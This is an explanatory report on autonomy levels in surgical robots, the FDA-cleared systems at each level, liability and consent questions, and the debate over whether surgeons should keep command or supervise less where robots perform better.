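# Oversight and liability as surgical robots move toward autonomous operation

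## Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

A surgical robot is a machine with computer-controlled moving parts that holds or moves an instrument inside a patient's body. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) dates the first one to 1985, when surgeons used the PUMA 200 arm for brain biopsies. The best known today is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 surgeons have performed more than 12 million operations with it.

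Nearly all surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them. A few do some of the cutting on their own, and laboratories are building robots that would do much more. This raises the questions of who should supervise such a robot while it operates and who should compensate the patient if it causes harm. Both questions are harder to answer if the robot operates better than the surgeon supervising it.

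Oversight and liability for a surgical robot depend on what the robot does by itself and what it leaves to the surgeon. Engineers grade this with an autonomy level from 0 to 5. The scale is less exact than it looks, and experts' ratings of the same robot differ by up to four levels.

### Three ways to move an instrument

In teleoperated systems such as da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, watches a camera picture from inside the body and moves hand controls that direct the instruments. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, point out that the computer still has to calculate how each joint of the arm must turn for the tip to go where the surgeon wants it. It can also filter out a tremor. The surgeon makes all the decisions, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop.

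Orthopaedic surgeons use the Mako robot for joint replacement. The surgeon holds and moves the cutting tool, and the robot's arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the bone that the surgical plan marks for removal.

Other robots execute a plan that the surgeon has approved. An early example is ROBODOC, now sold as TSolution One, which mills bone to fit an artificial joint. In the knee procedure that Yip and Das describe, surgeons first implant titanium pins in the leg as landmarks, and a CT scan records the pins and the bone. Software works out a cutting path from the scan, and the surgeon checks it. In the operating room, the system matches the scan to the leg, and the robot mills the cavity while the surgeon supervises. This method suits bone because bone is stiff, so a path planned from the scan still fits during the operation, whereas a bowel or gallbladder changes shape when touched.

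The third kind of control is a learned policy, a program trained on recorded operations or in simulation to turn camera images and instrument positions into the robot's next movements. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, propose a design that uses two models in sequence. If the surgeon asks for the forceps to pull a flap of tissue taut, the first model uses that instruction and the video to estimate how the tissue has deformed and where the instruments are, then gives each instrument a direction to move in. The second model converts those directions into changes of position, angle and speed. Wang and colleagues would confine such a robot to well-defined subtasks, such as holding tissue under tension or stopping a bleed, because they think it cannot yet perform an operation from start to finish.

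Supervision changes greatly when a robot follows a learned policy instead of a plan, because the surgeon no longer has a milling path to inspect before the first cut. The surgeon has only the policy's record in earlier cases, so the checking has to happen either long before the operation or while the robot is moving.

### Six levels and four functions

The usual scale comes from an editorial by a group of robotics researchers. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noticed that self-driving cars had official levels of automation and medical robots had none, and offered six levels as one possible framework:

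- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots here.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The robot guides or steadies the movement, and the human keeps continuous control.
- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The human starts a task and the robot performs it. The example is a row of stitches: the surgeon indicates where it should go, then monitors and intervenes as needed.
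- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot works out strategies for a task, and the human picks one or approves the robot's choice.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a trainee who operates while a senior surgeon looks on.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs the whole operation and needs no human. In 2017 the editorial placed this in "the realm of science fiction".

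A second framework assesses autonomy one function at a time. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, divides a task into four functions in its technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017): *generate* the options, *select* one, *execute* it and *monitor* the result. The human, the machine or both can perform each function. The report gives three methods for turning these assignments into a degree of autonomy (descriptive, binary and weighted), but no way to convert a grade from one method into a grade from another, as Chinzei (2019) notes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*. The official guidance therefore does not produce a single number either.

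The two frameworks are most useful together. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) redefines the six levels in terms of the four functions, and its definitions are precise enough to apply step by step to an actual operation.

### One operation at six levels

To remove a gallbladder through small cuts in the abdomen, the surgeon first clears away fat and connective tissue to find the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that feeds it. The surgeon clips both shut and cuts them, then separates the gallbladder from the underside of the liver and takes it out of the body. Surgeons most fear mistakenly clipping or cutting the main bile duct, which lies close by and can look like the gallbladder's duct.

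Level 0 in Lee and colleagues' version involves no robot. The surgeon decides how to approach the duct, holds the instruments and watches the result.

At level 1, the surgeon still generates, selects, executes and monitors every action, but works through a robot that steadies the hand or tracks the tools. The robot may also resist when an instrument moves towards a forbidden area. Hospitals now perform gallbladder surgery with da Vinci at this level.

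Level 2 is the lowest level at which the surgeon's hands come off the controls. The surgeon finds the duct, marks where the clips should go and tells the robot to place them. The robot performs that one task using a preprogrammed routine and monitors its own progress. It cannot work out where a clip belongs, so if the surgeon has marked the wrong duct, the robot will clip it. When the task is done, the surgeon takes back control for the next step. Engineers call a transfer of control in either direction a handoff.

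Level 3 is the first level at which the robot generates options. It proposes several ways of doing the dissection based on the patient's scans, and the surgeon selects or revises one. The robot then carries out the approved plan, updating it from live images. Under this arrangement, called supervised autonomy, the surgeon watches the robot and can override it by stopping or replacing its action if something goes wrong.

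At level 4, the robot also selects the highest-rated plan and presents it to the surgeon. Once the surgeon approves the plan, the robot performs the whole gallbladder removal, making small changes as it goes. If it meets something well outside the plan, such as a gallbladder so inflamed that the duct is hard to make out, it may prompt the surgeon to take over. Under the definition, a level 4 robot requests help when its uncertainty exceeds the limits for guaranteed safety, but it must also be able to finish the operation if no help comes. Lee and colleagues do not say how a robot could meet both conditions in the same patient.

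At level 5, the robot decides how to prepare for the operation, chooses its approach and deals with any complication, and nobody approves its plan. A surgeon may still watch and step in, but the robot should never need help.

The robot carries out the task from level 2, generates the options from level 3, and selects among them from level 4. At level 5, the surgeon's approval is no longer required. The surgeon and the robot share monitoring from level 2 upwards.

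### How many robots sit at each level

Lee and colleagues used this scale to grade the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They searched three FDA databases, most recently in December 2023, and one researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. They found 49 different robots and graded 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

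The three robots at level 3 perform narrow tasks. TSolution One mills bone, iSR'obot Mona Lisa guides needles for prostate biopsies, and ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplants. Level 2 includes AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water along a pre-planned map. It also includes Senhance, which surgeons use in the abdomen but which mainly automates the camera and visual guidance. None of the seven robots above level 1 comes close to performing the gallbladder removal described for levels 3 and 4.

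Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data. Most of the robots without it were at level 1, where 13 of 42 had such data, compared with three of the four at level 2 and all three at level 3. Two robots had machine learning features according to their FDA documents. The makers of three others advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention them.

These figures are weak evidence for the trend towards greater autonomy that Lee and colleagues see in them. New level 2 robots did appear from 2017 on, but the FDA first cleared all three level 3 robots in 2015 or earlier, and it cleared no new robots at level 3 or above in the following eight years.

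Levels of autonomy do not seem to have changed much since 2023, although counts by level for later years are hard to find. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Ottava, a Johnson & Johnson robot for operations such as appendix removal (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). The surgeon operates it from a console, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026), so Lee and colleagues would presumably put it at level 1. In September the FDA cleared a new instrument for Medtronic's console-operated robot Hugo (Ortho Spine News, *Medtronic announces FDA clearance for LigaSure™ RAS Maryland instrument*, 2026). Kelly describes a steady stream of new systems, many of them meant to compete with Intuitive. There are now more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on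 safety and promise*, though that figure may not follow Lee and colleagues' definition of a surgical robot. These developments suggest more competition at level 1 and little movement to higher levels. The FDA is still preparing for more autonomous robots, and scheduled a two-day workshop for the start of December 2026 on *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026).

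### Why the graders disagree

Lee and colleagues' counts are the best available, but they depend on how the team interpreted the scale, and other experts interpret it differently. The table shows how five publications grade teleoperation and bone milling.

| Publication | Teleoperation | Bone milling |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2017) | 0 | not graded |
| Yip and Das (2017), on a four-step scale of their own | "direct control", the lowest step | "supervised autonomy", the third step |
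| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues (2024) | 0, 1 or 2, depending on the operation | 0 in 1992, 2 in 2000, 3 in 2012 |
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | 1 | 3 |
| Gumbs and colleagues (2026) | 1 | 4 |

Some of the disagreement over levels is only about where to start counting, so "level 1" in one paper and "level 0" in another may well describe the same robot. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot, which puts da Vinci at level 1. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, place teleoperation at level 0 and conclude that commercial surgical robots as a group are still at that level.

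The dispute over bone milling is substantive. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, classify it as level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the bone once the surgeon has approved the plan and aligned it with the patient's anatomy. They also place laser eye surgery at level 4, since the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They put heart pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name", because a pacemaker senses, decides and acts for years without a doctor. They conclude that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous.

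Lee and colleagues consider where the plan came from and who chose it. By their definition, a level 4 robot must select the best plan itself and adjust it during the operation, and a milling robot does neither. This seems the better reading of Yang and colleagues' scale, in which a level 4 robot makes medical decisions. But a strict grader could put TSolution One at level 2 instead of the level 3 that Lee and colleagues give it. Their level 3 requires a robot to constantly monitor the surgical site and update its strategy, whereas Rivero-Moreno and colleagues say that TSolution One cannot tell one type of tissue from another and simply carries out its scheduled cuts.

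Attanasio and colleagues distinguish *automatic* systems from *autonomous* ones. An automatic system behaves predictably and can absorb small variations, but it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system can cope with a large change because it can make a new plan. By that test, bone milling and laser eye surgery are automatic, however much of the cutting the machine does, and Gumbs and colleagues themselves grant that the autonomy in their examples is "programmed rather than learned". Their point still has some force for supervision, because a surgeon whose hands are off the tool has to notice trouble and react to it whichever word applies to the machine.

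The scale fits learned policies badly because the level number does not record whether a robot's movements are preprogrammed or chosen by a model. Lee and colleagues define level 2 by preprogrammed, predictable actions. Wang and colleagues place their proposed robot at levels 2 to 3, with the surgeon selecting each task and the model choosing small movements within limits approved in advance. The surgeon and robot divide the work much as they do in Lee and colleagues' level 2, but the movements do not come from a fixed routine.

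Positions on how autonomous surgical robots are range from no autonomy to Level 4. Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that every robot it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control and so has no autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor. At the other end, Jacobs, a trauma surgeon, writes that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4" and mentions gallbladder removals by AI-trained robots without direct human intervention, but does not say whether the tissue came from patients or animals. Lee and colleagues counted only products that hospitals can buy, not experimental robots.

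### What a level leaves out

A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean greater danger, as two robots from Lee and colleagues' review show. ARTAS, at level 3, takes hair follicles out of the scalp, where an error might mean the patient loses some hair. Da Vinci, at level 1, works deep in the abdomen and pelvis, close to large blood vessels, where an error can be fatal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure and that their levels do not fully capture it.

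Chinzei, who led the working group for the first international safety standard for surgical robots, considers one of the main messages of the IEC technical report to be that risk does not necessarily rise or fall with autonomy. The report lists lower overall risk among the reasons for building autonomy into a device. In Chinzei's summary, autonomy creates no new hazards, but it creates new ways for existing ones to arise. A drill in the wrong place does the same damage whether the surgeon or the robot steered it there. But autonomy adds the possibility that the operator loses track of what the machine is doing, a failure that has caused fatal accidents in aviation.

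Yang and colleagues were more concerned, expecting the risk of harmful malfunctions to grow as robots took on more of the perception and decisions and humans oversaw less. Both sides argue from how such machines work rather than from patient outcomes, and their views are closer than they sound. When a given robot does more of the work in a given operation, the patient loses some of the protection of the surgeon's control but also avoids some of the surgeon's errors. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each operation.

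The scale also doesn't measure skill. A clumsy robot that chooses its own plan ranks higher, at level 4, than a superb one that places a single stitch on command, at level 2. A level describes how people have agreed to divide the work, not what the robot could do if allowed. Yip and Das write that da Vinci is technically capable of moving by itself but lacks approval to do so. They also see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold Mako's cutting tool, and attribute that arrangement to the FDA's approval process and to how much of the operation seemed safe to hand to a computer.

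### Four legal terms

Attanasio and colleagues report that Intuitive, whose robot leaves every decision to the surgeon, has been able to claim that the surgeon is fully responsible unless the equipment fails. That claim gets weaker as the robot does more. Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable if an autonomous system harms someone.

If a level 3 robot clips a patient's main bile duct while following a plan the surgeon approved, four terms cover most of what the patient's lawyer might argue.

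*Malpractice* is harm that a clinician causes by falling below the profession's standard of care, so the dispute would be over whether a competent surgeon would have rejected the plan or stopped the robot in time. *Product liability* requires a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product, so the patient would have to identify a defect in the robot or its software. *Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness, so a company could owe compensation even if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution. *Enterprise liability* falls on the hospital or health system rather than the individual clinician, so the patient would not have to work out who in the operating room made the mistake.

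## The case for keeping the surgeon in command

When asked who is accountable, surgeons tend to name themselves. On this view, the surgeon chooses each step of the operation, can stop the robot at any moment and answers for the result. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a surgeon who told a focus group that responsibility "at the end of the day falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from King's College London, contains the fullest ethical argument for keeping the surgeon in command. The team is enthusiastic about surgical robots, and one member, Prokar Dasgupta, recently used one to operate from London on a patient in Gibraltar. Yet he insists in King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) that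 "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers".

*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), holds that the surgeon remains the final decision-maker even with AI assistance. A second SAGES white paper, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025 working draft), covers regulation. In a column for the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs asks for clear accountability but does not say that a surgeon must approve every step. The column gives his own opinion, not the College's policy.

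### Emergencies and unusual anatomy

Granados and colleagues expect AI that learns from data to struggle with emergencies, unusual cases and operations that nobody has done before. They say developers have so far trained surgical models on too few cases, often only dozens. A patient whose bile duct runs in an unexpected place may not resemble any case in the training set. A surgeon can at least reason from general anatomy, slow down or call a colleague.

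Guzman and colleagues add that surgical mistakes are hard to reverse. A doctor may catch a misread scan before anyone acts on it, but a cut to the bile duct can't be undone. Their draft therefore puts systems that guide a surgeon in real time in a moderate-risk tier, and systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves in the highest tier. For the highest tier, they want extensive clinical trials, compulsory registries and automatic shutdown triggers.

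This is a good argument for having a surgeon decide before the robot moves, but a weaker one for having a surgeon watch while it moves, because if there is no time to cross-check a recommendation, there may be no time to stop a cut either. The point about rare cases also needs a comparison between robots and surgeons, which nobody in this group supplies, since surgeons see few rare cases too and some handle them badly.

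### The surgeon's knowledge of the case

The surgeon has usually examined the patient, read the history and discussed what the operation is for. Granados and colleagues argue that surgeons generally have the best access to the context of an operation, and that authority in the operating room centres on them for that reason.

It is hard to dispute that the surgeon currently has more information than the robot. Most of the data that researchers collect during surgery is video from inside the body, which leaves out a great deal. But the same paper predicts systems that combine the patient's records and scans with sound, the robot's movements and signals from the patient's body. If that prediction is right, the surgeon's advantage will shrink. The surgeon may still know better what the patient cares about, such as whether a higher chance of cure is worth a risk of incontinence, though a surgeon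 could settle that before the operation and write it into the plan.

### One chain of command

When a patient starts bleeding, the anaesthetist, nurses and assistants need one set of instructions. Granados and colleagues worry that showing an AI's decisions to everyone at once would leave the team unsure who is in charge. Someone would also need the expertise to judge those decisions. Granados and colleagues would have the AI report to the core decision-makers, and the surgeon would then instruct the rest of the team.

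This is in tension with other parts of their paper. They also want AI to inform the whole team and help junior members speak up, and they warn that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns. Both aims can be met if one person decides and everyone can see the evidence. Restricting who sees the evidence as well seems a mistake, because a nurse who can see that the AI rates the surgeon's choice as dangerous is a useful check.

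The surgical team needs a chain of command even if the robot is more skilled than the surgeon. However, this need only shows that someone must have final authority. By itself, it would equally support a rule that everyone follows the robot.

### Consent to a named person

Patients often agree to an operation because they trust a particular surgeon. Jacobs describes how, when he needed major surgery, he picked a surgeon who had done the procedure many times and found it comforting to see that surgeon immediately before and after the operation. If a robot does the cutting autonomously, such a patient has arguably not received what they agreed to.

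The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also starts from patient autonomy but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that patients, who bear the risks, should be free to accept or decline AI assistance, and that debates about surgical AI wrongly treat surgeons as the main stakeholders. That seems right as far as consent goes, since a patient's right to choose is a reason not to substitute a robot secretly, but not a reason to refuse one to a well-informed patient who prefers it.

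Both sides should be able to agree on disclosure. Jacobs lists five things patients must understand: which procedure they are having, "who—or what" is performing it, the expected outcome, the risks, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues want the surgeon to explain how human and machine divide the work, how the surgeon will check and override the AI, and what training the surgeon has had with it. They also want patients to hear about alternatives, including how care might differ without AI. They suggest that failing to tell a patient about missing certification could breach informed consent even if the surgeon operated competently, though this is a proposal, not a court ruling. Granados and colleagues would separate consent to AI in the operation from consent to later use of the patient's data, so that a patient could accept the first and refuse the second.

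For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 surgical patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between April and July 2025 and asked what information they would need before deciding about such surgery. Nearly all (98%) wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% the risk of unexpected complications, 86% the team's experience with robotic surgery, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Only 22% asked about payments between the hospital or surgeon and the robot's maker. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement a surgeon would also be expected to mention.

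### What patients and the public think

In Wu and colleagues' study of 50 patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Under half were highly willing if the robot would control the instruments, and 14% if it would control decisions that could leave them disabled. All 50 expected a surgeon to be in the room. Several feared that surgeons who rely on robots would lose the skill to take over, which would weaken the surgeon's command of the operation.

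The sample is small, even though the researchers contacted 572 people. They also began each interview by describing the benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have raised the 56% figure.

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,221 US adults recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Respondents were less favourable to fully autonomous robots than to robots that a surgeon controls or that only guide the surgeon. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to worries about safety, reliability and lost time. That explanation is shaky because answers to the safety questions barely correlated with one another, and neither did answers to the reliability questions. The survey also dates from October 2020, well before most people had used a capable AI system.

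Granados and colleagues state flatly that the public is not ready for fully automated surgery. They cite the Royal Academy of Engineering's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025), the record of a public discussion on health and transport held in London on 14 July 2025. Such a discussion can bring out people's reasons for a view, but it can't show how many people hold it.

Across the surveys, people want a surgeon involved. The surveys don't show what people would choose if they knew the robot had the better record, although Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 727 members of the public that comes close. In it, 72% believed robotic surgery gave better outcomes, yet 55% preferred conventional surgery. Surgeons controlled those robots, so people might be even more reluctant to choose an autonomous one.

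### Options with probabilities

Granados and colleagues propose a way to keep the surgeon in command. The AI generates several options for the next step, each with a probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval, a range showing how uncertain the estimate is. The surgeon then has to "select, modify, and execute" one of them. During the removal of a badly inflamed gallbladder, for example, the screen might show options to continue the dissection, remove only part of the gallbladder or switch to open surgery. The surgeon might choose to continue but from a different side, and would then tell the team.

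If "execute" means that the surgeon makes the cut, the robot does less than at Lee and colleagues' level 3, where it carries out the plan the surgeon picks. Bone-milling robots already go further. Granados and colleagues probably don't intend the word that strictly, because elsewhere they accept that robots may perform narrow tasks such as suturing under supervision, with surgeons deciding which steps to delegate.

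Their own forecast complicates the case for keeping the surgeon in command. They write that future AI will "almost certainly outperform human surgeons in predicting intraoperative outcomes", thanks to its computing power and ability to analyse many kinds of data at once. Suppose the AI gives one option a 95% chance of a good outcome and another 85%, and the surgeon picks the second. If the AI's estimates are better than the surgeon's, patients will on average do worse when surgeons overrule it, except where the surgeon knows something the AI doesn't.

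Some evidence from outside surgery supports this worry. Granados and colleagues cite a 2024 review of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that humans working with AI did better on average than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. So a surgeon who chooses among an AI's options may well do better than an unaided surgeon but worse than the AI alone. Granados and colleagues call for more experiments in surgery, which is reasonable, but they keep the surgeon in charge without waiting for the results.

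Their remaining reason is liability. They think blame is ambiguous when a human and an algorithm share a decision, and that having the surgeon choose makes it clear who is responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

A clear answer about who is responsible can still be unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

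One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had given them misleading instruments and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), pilots are in a similar position because software controls the aircraft for most of a flight, while US regulations hold them responsible throughout.

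A surgeon could be in the same position, choosing within seconds from a list of options that a model produced for reasons nobody in the room can inspect. If the patient is harmed, the surgeon will be on record as having selected the option. Refusing the AI's advice may not protect the surgeon from blame. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a public survey in which doctors who rejected an AI's suggestion to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly.

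For *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues surveyed 2,191 people in 78 countries in 2020. They gave respondents five stories about surgical robots in which a patient had a bad result, and asked who was most responsible.

| Story | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Complication while a surgeon controls the robot | Surgeon 68% |
| Robotic telescope gives the surgeon wrong information | Manufacturer 70% |
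| Robot malfunctions while carrying out a surgeon's sound plan | Manufacturer 63% |
| Surgeon decides to operate, robot operates independently | Surgeon 46% |
| Robot makes every decision and operates | Manufacturer 37%, surgeon 33%, hospital 23% |

A third of respondents blamed the surgeon for an operation in which the surgeon made no decisions. This supports Elish, with some caveats. Respondents could name only one party, so they couldn't split the blame. The sample leaned towards men and people with medical training, and both groups were more inclined to blame surgeons. Responses to the second and third stories also suggest that people readily blame the manufacturer when they know the machine was at fault. A surgeon may be most exposed to blame when an operation goes badly and nobody can say why, which could happen often with a learned policy.

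The best reply to Elish is that she describes responsibility without control, whereas defenders of command want the surgeon to have both. A surgeon who can reject every option, change the chosen one and carry it out personally has far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Hashimoto and colleagues also want surgeons to earn certification for each AI tool by learning its known failures and when to override it. Hospitals would audit the tools, and developers would build in safeguards against using them on the wrong patients.

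Surgeons can also make the final decision without bearing all of the liability. Hashimoto and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only when the holes line up. In their example of a bile duct injury, two of the failures are the developer's, two are the hospital's and one is the surgeon's, so all three could share the liability.

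This reply works well for a surgeon who chooses from a list and makes the cut. It is much less convincing for a surgeon who watches a robot cut under a learned policy, because that surgeon stays in control only by noticing an error and taking over in time. Only experiments can show whether surgeons can do that. Certification doesn't solve the problem, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that surgeons cannot fully question the reasoning of many deep-learning models. If surgeons are too slow, those who want to keep them in command will have to confine robots to steps that a surgeon can stop, or give up the idea that the surgeon is responsible for whatever the robot does.

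## The case for less supervision where the robot does better

A surgeon's power to override a robot protects patients only while the surgeon's judgement is better than the robot's. If the robot becomes better at operating, each override risks replacing a good action with a worse one, and requiring a surgeon at every operation denies surgery to people who have no surgeon. Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, but roboticists, law professors, a former health executive and a libertarian think tank have each made parts of it. Several of them reject the conclusion that such robots should have less supervision.

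### Overriding a better operator

A robot might injure the bile duct in one of every thousand gallbladder removals, while the surgeon supervising it would injure it in three of every thousand. When the robot reaches for what looks like the wrong duct, the surgeon stops it, and sometimes this catches a real mistake. But a surgeon who misreads anatomy more often than the robot does will also stop it when it is right, and may then clip the wrong duct by hand. If that happens often enough, supervision causes more injuries than it prevents.

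The experiments on people working with AI that Granados and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, infers from them that where people do worse than the AI on their own, giving them the final decision makes the results worse. One such task was detecting fake reviews, which the AI alone got right 73% of the time. Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, consider this pessimistic conclusion premature because it pays too little attention to human learning. Supervisors might get better at knowing when to step in. Surgeons would find this hard to learn, though, because a surgeon who stops a robot may never find out what it would have done next.

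*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau, is mainly about diagnosis. They expect a doctor and a machine to do better together at first than either would alone, because they make different kinds of mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor has fewer of its mistakes to catch, and overruling it helps less often. The argument against letting surgeons override a robot therefore holds only if the robot is so far ahead that the surgeon can rarely add anything.

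### Variation between surgeons

A patient's result depends partly on who operates and how well that person performs that day. Schmidgall, Opfermann and colleagues (2025), in *Will your next surgeon be a robot?*, name the surgeon's "availability, skill, and day-to-day performance" as limits on surgical outcomes and ask how to remove them. In a review of automation in surgery, Loftus and colleagues add that fine motor dexterity declines with age and fatigue. They call technical errors the leading cause of preventable harm to surgical patients, ahead of errors of diagnosis and judgement. Yip and Das expect autonomy to narrow the gap in care between experts and novices, and between cities and remote areas.

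Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University and one of Schmidgall's co-authors, had made a similar case with Justin Opfermann in Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann* (2022). Their robot sewed two ends of bowel together, a task in which one missed stitch can cause a leak and an infection. They wanted every patient to get the precision this requires, "independent of surgeon skill", and hypothesised that results would become more predictable.

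Consistency is also a drawback, however, because it extends to errors. If one surgeon misreads an unusual duct, a colleague in the next hospital may well read it correctly, whereas every robot running the same learned policy is likely to make the same mistake. Engineers who find the fault can correct it in all the robots at once, but someone has to notice it first, and a hospital that sees the unusual duct once a year may put the resulting injury down to bad luck.

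### Patients who have no surgeon

For someone who cannot reach a surgeon, the robot only has to be better than no operation, not better than a good surgeon. This is probably the strongest argument for relaxing supervision. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery (Meara et al., 2015) put the unmet need in low- and middle-income countries at 143 million operations a year.

The need has since grown. In *Surgical health policy 2025–35*, Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues (2025) estimate it at no less than 160 million operations a year. They compare the Commission's benchmark of 5,000 operations a year per 100,000 people with the number hospitals perform, which rose only from 234 million in 2008 to 266 million in 2019. Their estimate is of what populations should need, not of how many people are on waiting lists.

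Richer countries have a milder version of the problem. *ImitateCholec*, a paper describing a set of recordings for training robots to do gallbladder surgery, cites a predicted US shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Pierre Dupont, who develops heart-repair robots at Boston Children's Hospital, is more concerned with small hospitals. In Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* (2025), he says many clinicians see a given procedure only ten times a year and can't become as good at it as someone who does it daily. He thinks a robot with some learned autonomy could let such hospitals safely offer heart-valve repairs that patients now travel to big cities for.

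Poor countries are short of much more than surgeons, which weakens the access argument. Three-quarters of low-income countries miss the Commission's target of 20 surgical, anaesthetic and obstetric specialists per 100,000 people, and a robot surgeon replaces only the surgeon. Nepogodiev and colleagues also estimate that 3.5 million adults die within 30 days of surgery each year. They expect better hospital infrastructure to prevent deaths because it lets staff rescue patients from complications. Even if a robot operates well, a patient in a hospital without oxygen or intensive care may die of complications a week later.

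Obstetric procedures make up 35% of surgery in the least developed fifth of countries, and the Commission's three markers of essential surgery are emergency abdominal operations, caesarean sections and the treatment of open fractures. The developers are working on other operations, Krieger's team on gallbladders and tumours and Dupont on heart valves. This is partly a matter of money, since Dupont estimates that a surgical robot costs so much to develop that it needs a multibillion-dollar market.

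According to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review of the field, expensive technology is likely to do little for the shortage unless costs, training and logistics become much easier. The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* raises for debate whether freely available AI models might lower the price of the software. Hospitals would still have to buy the arms and instruments and pay the staff. *Global strategies for the diffusion of robotic surgery* reports few clinical studies of robotic surgery from poor settings and no robust comparison of its costs there with those of ordinary surgery.

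A distant surgeon could also operate the robot by remote control. *The evolution of radical prostatectomy* mentions two successful prostate removals in Angola by this method, which needs a very stable network and a local team. Remote surgery keeps a surgeon in control and brings surgical skill to places that lack it, but it can't increase the total hours that surgeons have available, as autonomy might. For the next few years, the access argument seems most convincing for a hospital that already has an operating room, an anaesthetist and nurses but can't find a specialist at night.

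### What developers ask for

Asked in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) whether his robot would work independently, Krieger answered, "Always surgeon supervision. Our goal is not to replace surgeons." He expects autonomy to arrive one function at a time, as it did in cars with braking and parking assistance. Suction and holding tissue might be automated within a few years, and whole procedures such as gallbladder removal much later. He told Medical Design Briefs that the robot would take over repetitive or technically demanding subtasks while the surgeon supervised and made the higher-level decisions.

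Dupont also wants to go gradually. He imagines the robot as a highly experienced colleague who talks the clinician through the procedure and asks for opinions along the way. He says no one has to worry yet about whether a robot might one day work with no clinician involved.

Permanent supervision weakens two of the arguments for autonomy. Results still depend partly on the surgeon's skill if the surgeon can intervene at any moment. And a surgeon who has to watch the whole operation may be less tired afterward but is no more available to other patients. Krieger's gradual approach makes sense while robots are unproven, but the large gains in access would come only if hospitals later relaxed supervision.

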